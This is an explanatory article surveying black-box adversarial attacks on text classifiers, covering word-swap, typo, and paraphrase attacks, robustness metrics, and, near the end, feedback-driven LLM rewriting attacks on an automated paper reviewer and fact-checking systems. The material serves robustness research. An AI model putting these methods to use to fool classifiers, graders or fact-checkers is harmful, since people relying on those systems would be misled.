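# Black-box adversarial attacks on text classifiers and what they measure

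## What is a black-box attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts mail into spam and legitimate messages, and a sentiment classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative ones. In a black-box attack, the attacker rewrites a text until the classifier gives the wrong answer. The attacker cannot see the program's inner workings and learns about it only by submitting texts and reading the answers.

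*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an open-source library of these attacks, gives a very short example. The classifier used BERT, a neural language model from 2018 that learns from a large body of general text before it is trained for a particular task. It classified the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with a probability of 99%. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changed the result to negative, with a probability of 100%. The attack that found this swap, TextFooler, comes from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which also gives longer examples. In one, a reviewer complains of characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally" estranged from reality. Changing these words to "engineered circumstances" and "fully" reversed the classification made by an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text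 word by word.

The classifier under attack is the *victim model*. An *adversarial example* is a text, altered only in permitted ways, that the victim model misclassifies even though the correct label has not changed. If the attacker had replaced "Perfect" with "Dreadful", the result would not have been an adversarial example, because "negative" would have been the correct label.

### What the attacker can see

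Attacks differ in how much of the victim model the attacker can see. An attacker with *score access* sees the probability the classifier gives each class. An attacker with *label-only access* (papers often say "hard-label") sees only the predicted class. A *white-box attack* uses the model's internals, usually its gradients, which describe how the model's error changes when each number in its input changes slightly.

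TextFooler works with score access: Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data but receives a confidence score with every prediction. The scores are worth a great deal. Suppose that one swap lowers the probability of "positive" from 99% to 80%. The label has not moved, and an attacker with label-only access has learned almost nothing, whereas an attacker with score access knows that the swap helped and can build on it. In their comparison of search algorithms, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, rank candidate texts by exactly this kind of progress:

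score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

Here x′ is the altered text, y the correct class, and F_y(x′) the probability that the victim model gives to y.

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that an attacker with access to gradients can rank all the candidate swaps by estimating their effects in one backward pass through the model, whereas a black-box attacker has to query the model for each swap. The estimate assumes that the error changes almost linearly near the original text and that each word's effect is independent of the others. Roth and colleagues think both assumptions usually fail, though the attacks tend to succeed anyway.

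A black-box attacker still knows something about the classifier. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of research on attacks against machine learning, point out that anyone attacking a classifier knows what task it performs, and so has a fair idea of what data it was trained on and what kinds of edit might affect it. The attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, craft adversarial examples against it, and try them on the victim model. The attacker usually has a limited *query budget*, which is the number of times they may call the victim model for one text.

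### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues break an attack into four parts, and their scheme makes it possible to say precisely how one attack differs from another.

An attack's *goal* is either untargeted, meaning any wrong class counts as success, or targeted, meaning only one particular wrong class does. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, as in most sentiment tasks.

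The *transformation* is the kind of edit the attack makes, such as a typo, a synonym swap or a paraphrase. Synonyms may come from a thesaurus, from a language model's predictions for a blanked-out word, or from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Ordinary embeddings also put "fast" near "slow", so many attacks use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

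*Constraints* are the rules that an altered text must meet to count. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a second paper from the same group, sorts them into four kinds and illustrates each with a line from Shakespeare's Sonnet 18. Changing the summer's day to a winter's day breaks a constraint on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks one on grammar. A version full of stray symbols breaks a limit on edit distance, the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Am I gonna compare thee" breaks the fourth kind because it keeps the meaning but would make a reader suspect tampering. Attacks enforce these rules with automatic checks, and people have to judge how well those checks protect meaning.

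The *search algorithm* picks which altered texts to try on the victim model. The table lists five attacks as Morris and colleagues catalogue them. Only HotFlip is white-box.

| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (2018) | Character insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbours | Edit distance | Greedy, most important words first |
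| Genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues (2018) | Swaps for nearby words in a counter-fitted embedding | Share of words changed, fluency under a language model, embedding distance | Genetic algorithm |
| TextFooler (2019) | Swaps for nearby words in a counter-fitted embedding | Embedding distance, same part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
| BAE (2020) | Words that BERT predicts for a blank | Sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
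| HotFlip (2017) | Word swaps chosen by gradient | Embedding similarity, same part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step |

TextFooler and the genetic attack make the same kind of swap but use different constraints and search algorithms. If one of them fools a classifier more often, the reason may be a better search or looser constraints, and the raw figures are not enough to tell which. Roth and colleagues note that the scheme does not easily fit attacks that train a model to write adversarial examples outright.

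### Why the attacker cannot try everything

The transformation and the constraints together fix the *search space*: all altered texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. Following Yoo and colleagues, with m constraints C_1 to C_m, each of them either true or false of a pair of texts, one can write it as a set:

S(x) = { x′ : the transformation can turn x into x′, and C_j(x, x′) is true for every j from 1 to m }

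If a text has W words and each word has T possible substitutes, word swaps can produce (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts before the constraints remove any. Each position has T + 1 choices because the original word may stay, and subtracting 1 leaves out the unaltered text. A 20-word review with 5 substitutes per word has 6^20 − 1 altered versions, or about 3.7 × 10^15. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take more than 100,000 years. TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms per word, which raises the maximum for the same review to about 10^34.

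The number is much smaller if the attacker changes only a few words. There are 100 ways to change exactly one word of that 20-word review, 4,750 ways to change two, and 142,500 ways to change three. An attacker with 4,850 queries could therefore test every swap of one or two words and know for certain whether any of them works. Most query budgets are too small to do this for longer texts. The film reviews in the IMDB collection that Jin and colleagues attacked average 215 words, and changing at most two words of such a review, again with five substitutes each, gives about 576,000 altered texts.

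Practical attacks stay far below these numbers. Against BERT, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries per review on reviews of about 20 words. A search that tests so few candidates depends on choosing them well, and it cannot guarantee that it has found the best one.

### Measuring the damage

Let f(x) be the class that the victim model predicts for a text x, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between the original and an altered version. For a text that the model classifies correctly, the *smallest breaking change* is

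d*(x) = min { d(x, x′) : x′ is in S(x) and f(x′) ≠ y }

d*(x) is the fewest edits within the search space that make the victim model misclassify the text x. If no permitted text fools the model, one can set d*(x) to infinity. Edits can be counted in words or characters, and the two counts can differ. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes one word but takes six character edits. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, a BERT classifier switched from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films", which is one edit by either count.

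By definition, any adversarial example that an attack finds is at least d*(x) away from the original, so its distance is only an upper bound on the smallest breaking change. Loosening the constraints can lower d*(x) but never raise it, because the search space still contains every text it had before.

Researchers mostly report the *attack success rate*, which is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a DeepWordBug attack on an LSTM using 200 film reviews. The model misclassified 43 reviews before the attack, and the attack skipped those. It found adversarial examples for 128 of the remaining 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The model still classified the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%.

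*Robust accuracy* at size k is the share of all texts that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change up to size k, meaning those with f(x) = y and d*(x) > k. The 14.5% accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy for the same search space, because some of the 29 surviving reviews may have adversarial examples that DeepWordBug missed. A lower bound requires a proof, exact or with a stated probability, that no permitted change up to size k alters the prediction. Such a proof is called *certified robustness*.

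### From spam filters to neural networks

These ideas are older than neural text classifiers. Spammers had long misspelled words that filters associated with spam and padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli date the first research on such evasion to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied linear spam filters, which add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a threshold. A few well-chosen changes, starting with the words with the largest weights, could defeat these filters and leave the message readable. Greedy attacks on neural networks also start with the most important words, but they have to estimate each word's importance from queries.

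Dalvi and colleagues assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and gave the attacker what amounts to label-only access, where the attacker can submit a message and learn whether the filter blocks it. They defined the "minimal adversarial cost" as the lowest cost of any message that gets through, which is an early form of d*(x) when every added or obscured word costs the same. Their algorithm for filters that record which words are present starts from a message that the filter lets through, then repeatedly undoes one change or replaces two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that against a linear filter the resulting message costs at most twice the minimum, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nelson, Rubinstein and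 colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Neural networks do not generally produce convex classes, so the guarantee does not carry over to them.

Around 2013, researchers found that tiny changes to images could fool neural networks, and similar work on neural text classifiers followed within a few years. HotFlip, DeepWordBug, the genetic attack and TextFooler all date from 2017 to 2019. Attacks on text need explicit constraints because any change to a sentence can be noticed, whereas an attacker can alter every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see.

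### Fooling a system and measuring it

An attack can show that someone could fool a system, or measure how much change the system withstands. Biggio and Roli write that their own group, which worked on spam and malware, wanted to get past a detector. Szegedy and colleagues, who worked on images, wanted to understand what a network had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would alter its answer.

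An attacker cares less about the size of a change than about its effect on the classifier. Biggio and Roli argue that a realistic attacker will choose, among all changes up to some limit, the one that makes the classifier most confident in the wrong answer. One valid adversarial example is enough to show that a classifier can be fooled, whether it came from a sophisticated algorithm or a chance typo.

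An attack's results depend on how well it searches, because a weak search can miss adversarial examples or find ones with larger changes than necessary. For example, in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear classifier that detected malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the classifier's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli judge that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. When Biggio and other colleagues followed the classifier's gradient instead, they could evade nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to defeat PDF detectors of the kind they had believed robust.

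## How often does random noise change a classifier's answer?

In the simplest black-box attack, the attacker changes the text at random, submits it, and repeats until the classifier errs or the query budget runs out. People also make such changes by accident when they mistype or misspell a word. Researchers therefore use random noise both to find adversarial examples and to estimate how well a system copes with ordinary mistakes, though it is much better suited to the second use.

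### Noise in machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared five kinds of noise. They tested translation systems, not classifiers, but their noise types reappear in later work on classification. Four of the five are synthetic:

- A *swap* exchanges two neighbouring letters, turning "noise" into "nosie". The first and last letters stay in place, so words of fewer than four letters do not change.
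- *Middle scrambling* shuffles all the letters between the first and the last ("nisoe").
- *Full scrambling* shuffles every letter ("iones").
- A *keyboard typo* replaces one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

The fifth kind, *natural noise*, consists of mistakes people actually made. Belinkov and Bisk collected them from Wikipedia's edit histories and from the writing of people learning German and Czech. They then swapped in a recorded misspelling wherever they had one, which changed 40% to 51% of the words in their test texts.

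The systems translated French, German and Czech talks into English. Belinkov and Bisk scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores for German.

| System | Clean text | Swaps | Full scrambling | Keyboard typos | Natural noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
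| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

Human readers handle noisy text far better than translation models do. A German speaker had no trouble translating a sentence whose words had their middle letters scrambled, which both char2char and Nematus failed to translate. Natural noise cut Google Translate's score on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and correcting the text first with Google's spell checker raised it only to 25.0.

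These error rates are very high, with a typo in every word or in every word of four letters or more. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues also tested lower rates in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). Their German system scored 34.2 on clean text, 32.7 when 2.4% of the words contained natural misspellings, 27.9 at 9.7%, and 12.5 at 39%.

Both groups also trained systems on noisy text. Belinkov and Bisk found that this helped mainly against the kind of noise used in training. A French charCNN trained on keyboard typos scored 38.9 on such typos, up from 8.3, but only 16.9 on natural noise, slightly below the 17.4 of the system trained on clean text. Training on natural noise raised the score on natural noise to 36.0 but lowered the score on clean text from 42.5 to 28.8. Of about 40 German misspellings they examined by hand, 34% came from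 the way words sound and 32% were missing letters, an error that none of their synthetic noise types produces.

Karpukhin and colleagues added random deletions and insertions to the swaps and substitutions. During training they left 60% of words clean and applied each of the four edits to 10%. This raised the German score from 12.5 to 23.3 at the highest rate of natural misspellings, but lowered the score on clean text by 0.7 points. Deletions mattered most, and without them the score on misspelled text was only 15.0. Training on synthetic noise can therefore prepare a system for natural noise if it includes the right kinds of error. The training made little difference on Reddit posts. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this to new words, foreign terms, emoticons and other features of style that random typos do not imitate.

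### Typos and classifiers built from large language models

A translation system has to translate every word, but a classifier only has to choose among a few classes and can often rely on the words that noise leaves intact. Recent tests partly support this for large language models, which can act as classifiers when a prompt lists the possible classes.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested 18 open models with a program that imitates human typing errors in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025). The program simulates hitting neighbouring keys, swaps letters only when different hands would type them, and puts more errors into longer words. One task was natural language inference, in which the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. On this task, one typo for every ten words left the Qwen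 models' accuracy almost unchanged, and seven for every ten lowered the OLMo models' accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. Typos had a larger effect on mathematical word problems, where Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest typo rate.

How the typos are generated also matters. Zhao and colleagues asked people whether the errors in sentences looked natural. In English, people accepted an average of 10 of 15 sentences from the typing program, but only 4.8 of 15 from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard. The realistic typos also reduced the models' performance less, perhaps because the training data contained similar ones. A test with unrealistic typos may therefore overstate the harm from real ones.

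Random noise can affect models of similar size very differently. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave 41 open models 500 voice-assistant requests to sort into 60 classes, such as playing music or setting an alarm. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, converting the requests to lower case had no effect, and swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average. Random typos did more damage, with reported drops ranging from 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 25.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 6.9 points, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean requests, lost 11.7.

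Ganesh and colleagues describe these drops as percentage points, but with 500 requests every drop must be a multiple of 0.2 points, and none of the four is. The figures do match relative drops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 259 clean requests right, and losing 67 of those is a loss of 25.9%. If the figures are relative, the drops for the four models range from 0.8 to 13.4 percentage points. Ganesh and colleagues generated the typos only once, and another random draw could easily change the best result, which is a drop of about four answers. They also do not state how many typos they inserted.

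In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to classify the sentiment of texts from four collections as they raised the severity of the noise from 0 to 1. They repeated each test five times. A straight line fitted to the model's accuracy falls over that range by 21 percentage points for IMDB film reviews, 37 for financial news, 41 for Yelp reviews and 42 for SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that accuracy falls least on IMDB because random guessing between two classes is right half the time, but SST-2 also has two classes and has the steepest fall. Length seems a likelier explanation, since a long review contains many clues to the writer's opinion and noise is unlikely to destroy them all.

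Some of the lost accuracy in that experiment comes from damage to the text rather than a weakness in the model. The noise includes dropping whole words, and a review that has lost the words expressing its opinion may no longer have a clear label, in which case it is not an adversarial example.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that with typos in up to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), larger models kept more of their accuracy than smaller ones but still lost some.

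### Average behaviour and the worst case

All these experiments measure how often a model errs, on average, when the changes are random. An attacker needs only one change that works. Greedy attacks, for example, put typos in selected words rather than random ones.

Let p be the share of altered texts in the search space that fool the victim model for a given original. If an attacker draws N altered texts independently, each with the same chance of selection, the probability of finding at least one adversarial example is

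P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a fraction p of the permitted texts fool the model, an attack that draws N of them independently at random fails with probability (1 − p)^N. When one text in a thousand fools the model, so that p = 0.001, the attacker has about a 10% chance of finding one with 100 draws and about a 95% chance with 3,000. In general, when p is small, the attacker needs roughly 3/p draws for a 95% chance of success.

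Random sampling is impractical when adversarial examples are very rare. A 20-word review with five possible substitutes per word has about 3.7 × 10^15 altered versions. If exactly one of them changes the model's answer, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 10^16 random draws, which is more than trying every version once.

With 50 substitutes per word, the same review has up to 10^34 altered versions. Even if only one in a million of them changes the model's answer, there are up to 10^28 adversarial examples. A search guided by the victim model's scores may find one in a few hundred queries, while random sampling would need about three million.

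Random drawing is also a poor way to find the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer. Suppose an attacker may change up to five words of that review, again with five substitutes for each, and draws uniformly from all the permitted texts. Of the about 51.6 million permitted texts, 48.5 million (94%) change exactly five words, and fewer than one in 10,000 change only one or two. Any adversarial example found this way will therefore probably contain close to the maximum number of changes, even if one would have been enough.

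### Measuring the share of texts that fool a model

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, set out to measure that share directly. Let S_r(x) be the set of permitted texts that differ from x in at most r words. Their robustness metric, PR, is the share of these texts that the model still classifies correctly:

PR(x) = |{ x′ in S_r(x) : f(x′) = y }| / |S_r(x)|

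The vertical bars count the members of a set. Within this set, p is simply 1 − PR(x), and a model withstands every permitted change of up to r words exactly when PR(x) = 1. The set is usually far too large to count, so Yang and colleagues draw N texts x_1 to x_N from it at random, each with the same probability, and use the share of correct answers as an estimate:

PR̂(x) = (1/N) × (number of draws x_i for which f(x_i) = y)

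Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far this estimate is likely to stray from the true value:

P( |PR̂(x) − PR(x)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

To keep the probability of an error of ε or more below δ, it is enough to choose

N > (1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

Yang and colleagues set ε to 0.025 and δ to 0.005. With these values the formula requires 4,794 draws, and they used 5,000 for each of 1,000 test texts, changing up to 25% of the words. The required number does not depend on the size of the search space, so a 200-word review needs no more draws than a 20-word one.

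For BERT on IMDB reviews, 90.66% of the texts had an estimated PR above 0.9, meaning the model gave the correct label in more than nine out of ten draws. But a directed attack from the same paper, also limited to changing fewer than 25% of the words, succeeded on 89.9% of the 1,000 reviews it targeted and changed about 4.5 words on average. If the two samples are comparable, at least four in five reviews keep the correct label under most random changes and also have an adversarial example that a search can find.

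The samples may not be quite comparable. Yang and colleagues attacked only reviews that BERT had classified correctly, but they do not say whether they selected the texts for random sampling in the same way. BERT misclassified 7.7% of the unmodified IMDB test reviews. If the random sample included such reviews, they could account for much of the 9.34% with a PR of 0.9 or less, and the headline figure would understate BERT's resistance to random substitutions.

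On MR, a collection of film reviews of about 20 words each, 90.97% of texts had a PR above 0.9 for BERT, compared with 79.22% for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions. BERT was also more robust to the directed attack, but the attack still succeeded on 65% of texts, compared with 74% for the BiLSTM.

Yang and colleagues conclude that almost every text has adversarial examples close to it, but that these make up a small proportion of the text's altered versions. They call these examples "on-manifold generalization errors". The manifold is the set of texts that natural language use could produce, and a generalization error is an ordinary mistake on a text that the model did not see in training. On this account, writers choose among synonyms more or less at random, so every combination of synonyms is a text that someone might have written, and an attack finds the few that the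 model would already get wrong.

The rarity of these failures explains how a model can do well in everyday use and still be easy to attack, but this explanation relies heavily on treating random substitutions as a stand-in for everyday writing. Writers choose words to fit their context, and someone who writes "a strong cup of coffee" is unlikely to write "a powerful cup of coffee". Replacing up to a quarter of a review's words independently will often produce combinations that no one would write. The sampling experiment shows that failures are rare among the substituted texts, but it doesn't show whether those texts resemble natural writing.

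Sampling cannot prove that a text has no adversarial examples. If all 5,000 random draws give the correct label, we can say with 95% confidence that p, the probability that a draw gives a wrong label, is below about 0.06%. That is not enough to establish robust accuracy, which requires that no allowed change to the text produces a wrong label.

### What random noise can estimate

Random noise is the right test when errors are accidental. Suppose a random typo gets a spam message past a filter once in a thousand times. That 0.1% rate is the relevant figure for a sender who makes typos without trying to evade the filter. But a spammer who can submit 3,000 differently misspelled versions has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, if the outcomes are independent.

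Such tests are also easy to run. They need only the predicted class, and the tester can submit all the draws at once because none depends on an earlier result. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error here as well. If the tester draws 5,000 messages independently and gives each its own random typos, the measured failure rate has a more than 99% chance of being within 2.5 percentage points of the true rate.

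That margin covers only chance in drawing the sample. The result will still mislead if the noise differs from users' mistakes. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) criticises much of the earlier work on character noise for using edits chosen to probe a model, and bases its own typos on the keyboard and ordinary typing mistakes. Dictated messages contain other errors. Speech recognition may replace a word with one that sounds similar, and an AI-based transcription system may rewrite the whole sentence, so a test with keyboard typos provides little evidence of how a classifier will handle either.

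## How do paraphrasing attacks work?

Random noise alters words or letters one at a time. A paraphrasing attack rewrites the whole sentence, usually with a program trained to express the same content in other words. In its plain form the attack is a short loop:

1. Generate a batch of paraphrases of the original text.
2. Discard those that fail the constraints, such as a minimum similarity to the original.
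3. Submit the rest to the victim model.
4. Keep any paraphrase that changes the predicted class.

As with random noise, the attacker needs only the classifier's labels and can submit the whole batch at once. The candidates are still sampled at random, but from a paraphraser that is much more likely to produce some rewordings than others.

Three designs from 2017 and 2018 differ mainly in where the paraphrases come from.

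### Asking for a particular sentence structure

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) built SCPN, a paraphraser that takes a sentence and a target grammatical structure as input. They trained it on more than 50 million sentence pairs, each made up of an English sentence from a Czech–English corpus and an English machine translation of its Czech counterpart. A parser labelled the sentences with their structures, and the network learned to produce one sentence of a pair from the other and the target structure.

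Writing out a full parse tree for every request would be tedious, so the user supplies only a template, the top two levels of the tree. The template of "She drove home", for example, is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full parse tree for the input sentence, and a second network generates the paraphrase.

For the attack, Iyyer and colleagues used ten templates drawn at random from the twenty most common in their collection. They filtered out paraphrases that shared too little wording with the original or scored too low on an embedding-based measure of similarity. The victim models were two bidirectional LSTMs. One classified the sentiment of film-review sentences from the SST dataset, and the other judged whether one short sentence followed from another in pairs from the SICK dataset. As a baseline, Iyyer and colleagues took the ten most probable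 results of translating each sentence into Czech and back.

At least one SCPN paraphrase changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one for 41.8% of the held-out SST sentences, compared with 20.2% for plain back-translation. On SICK, the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%.

Three crowd workers labelled each of 100 adversarial examples per method to check whether the paraphrases preserved the meaning. On SST, 77.1% of SCPN's examples kept their original label, against 68.1% for back-translation. On SICK, back-translation did slightly better, with 81.0% against 77.7%. Multiplying SCPN's rates by the share of inputs for which it found adversarial examples suggests that it found valid ones for about 32% of SST sentences and 26% of SICK pairs. These are rough estimates, because an input may have several adversarial examples, only some of them valid.

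One successful rewrite moved the end of "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to the front of the sentence. Another dropped the words "moody, heartbreaking" from a review's description of a film. When a template does not suit a sentence, the network drops content to make the sentence fit.

### Ranking back-translations and turning them into rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, also used back-translation, but they ranked the results by how well they seemed to preserve the meaning. Their system translates a sentence x into Portuguese and French and then back into English. P(x′|x) is the probability that this process gives to the paraphrase x′. The score is

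S(x, x′) = min( 1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x) )

The denominator is the probability of getting the original sentence back. Without it, scores for different sentences would not be comparable, because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, each gets a smaller share of the probability. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowd workers' judgements to set the threshold at 0.0008, so a paraphrase passes if it is at least 1/1,250 as probable as the original.

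The attack tries the generated paraphrases in descending order of similarity score until one changes the prediction or the score falls below the threshold. The first paraphrase to succeed is therefore the one with the highest similarity to the original, as measured by the score, among those that would change the prediction.

One victim model was a fastText sentiment classifier, which represents a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the attack on 100 review sentences that the model had classified correctly. At least ten workers rated how close each adversarial example was in meaning to the original, from 1 to 5, and an example counted as a success only if its median rating was 4 or more. The attack succeeded on 26 of the 100 sentences. On a second task, answering questions about images, it succeeded on 36 of 100. Because these rates already include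 the human check, they are best compared with SCPN's estimated 32% rather than its 41.8%, though the victim models and texts still differ.

The score does not always rank the best adversarial example first. When workers could choose the best of the five highest-ranked examples, the success rate on sentiment analysis rose from 26% to 33%.

Ribeiro and colleagues then looked for edits that would work on many texts. Their program takes each adversarial example, isolates the part that changed, and turns it into a search-and-replace rule such as "movie → film". It also tries versions that include a neighbouring word or replace a word with its part of speech. It discards rules that it estimates produce text equivalent to the original less than 90% of the time. From the rest, it repeatedly adds the rule that contributes most to the set, favouring rules that change predictions no earlier rule has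 changed. A person then accepts or rejects each rule.

Replacing "movie" with "film" flipped 2% of the sentiment model's correct predictions, and replacing "is" with "was" flipped 4%. Twenty-six people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing wrote up to ten rules each. Their rules flipped 3.3% of correct predictions on average, while the generated rules that the same people accepted flipped 10.9%. An attacker who has such a rule can test it on a new text with a single query.

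### Searching near a sentence in latent space

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, replaced the paraphraser with a generative model, which produces a sentence from a list of 100 numbers. The set of all such lists is the model's latent space, and nearby points in it should produce similar sentences. A second network, the inverter, works in the other direction and finds the point z′ that corresponds to a given sentence x. With G as the generator, the attack looks for

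z* = the point z closest to z′ for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The simple version of the search draws 100 random points within a distance of 0.01 from z′, turns each into a sentence, and submits the sentences to the classifier. If none changes the prediction, it draws another 100 points at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on outwards. Once a batch contains at least one sentence that changes the prediction, the search returns the one whose point is closest to z′. Another version starts with a wide radius and narrows it whenever it finds such a sentence, which made the search about four times as fast.

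Because the search keeps going until something changes the prediction, its success rate doesn't measure the classifier's robustness. Zhao, Dua and Singh compared distances instead. They attacked three natural language inference classifiers by rewriting only the second sentence of each pair. Across 1,260 test sentences, the average distance was 0.12 for the least accurate classifier (62% accuracy), 0.14 for an LSTM (70%) and 0.26 for a TreeLSTM (89%), which also uses each sentence's grammatical structure. At a distance of 0.26, the simple search would have used about 2,600 queries.

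The rewrites that fooled the TreeLSTM were farther from the originals and preserved less of their meaning. In a pilot study of 20 sentence pairs with four responses per question, people judged 81% of the rewrites that fooled the LSTM to be similar to the original, but only 58% of those that fooled the TreeLSTM. In one pair, the first sentence described a man walking among large trees, and the attack changed the second from "The man is lost in the woods" to "The man is lost in a bed". The TreeLSTM changed its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", which is arguably correct. If so, the rewrite is not an adversarial example. Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that their method assumes that small moves in latent space leave the correct label unchanged.

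### What a small batch can miss

A failed attack that tried only ten or even fifty paraphrases is weak evidence of robustness. If 1% of a paraphraser's outputs would fool the victim model, ten independent draws have about a 10% chance of including one, and fifty have about a 39% chance. If a classifier withstands ten independent paraphrases, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of the paraphraser's outputs would fool it. After fifty, the limit is still about 6%. The evidence is even weaker when the paraphrases resemble one another, as the top results of a translation system often do.

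The loop also discards information. Neither SCPN nor Ribeiro and colleagues' attack uses the victim model's scores, so after a failed batch, neither takes the obvious next step of varying the paraphrase that most lowered the probability of the correct class. The latent-space search uses the victim model's answers to decide how far from the original to look, but not in which direction. Iyyer and colleagues suggested using the victim model's responses to choose templates, but left this for future work.

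A successful paraphrase also reveals little about the smallest change that would fool the classifier. Back-translation made four wording changes to a review, including "every nanosecond" to "each nanosecond" and "far more pleasurable" to "much more enjoyable", and the sentiment model then gave the wrong answer. One of those changes might have been enough, but the attack did not test them separately. An attacker could undo them one by one, much as Lowd and Meek's algorithm did with spam, but this is harder when the paraphrase has also reordered the sentence.

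The size of the rewrite depends heavily on whether a person or a program produces it. In Ribeiro and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the automatic attack changed an average of 9.0 characters, while people trying to fool the same model changed 43.3 and succeeded about as often.

### Rewriting with language models and feedback

A large language model can use its earlier paraphrases and the classifier's responses to write the next one. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the attacking model first writes several paraphrases of a passage from a scientific paper, and an automated reviewer scores the paper with each version. The attacking model then receives the paraphrases and their scores as examples, with an instruction to write one that will score higher. A filter rejects any paraphrase that falls below a minimum similarity to the original or is much less predictable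 to a language model than the original. This attack targets a grader, but an attacker who can see a classifier's scores could run the same loop to raise the probability of a wrong class. Genetic and sampling attacks also build on earlier candidates, but they use a fixed rule to choose which to keep.

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested what feedback adds when the attacker sees only the predicted label. The targets were four fact-checking systems that look up evidence for a political claim and classify the claim as true or false. The attack uses two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The first rewrites the claim, and the second analyzes the result and revises the first one's instructions. Each rewrite must pass two automatic similarity measures, a GPT-4o check that the central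 assertion is the same, and a fluency check. The attack could query the target system at most 10 times per claim.

Bethany and colleagues tested three versions of the attack on 500 claims. The first kept the instructions fixed, so it was effectively the plain loop with a better paraphraser. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Fact-checking system | No feedback | Feedback on the last attempt | Feedback on all attempts |
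|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar, with live web search | 14.6% | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| ICL (Qwen2-VL-72B with Google Search) | 20.1% | 25.0% | 30.4% |
| Verifact (GPT-4o-mini with Google Search) | 35.9% | 39.6% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords | 95.0% | 93.1% | 97.0% |

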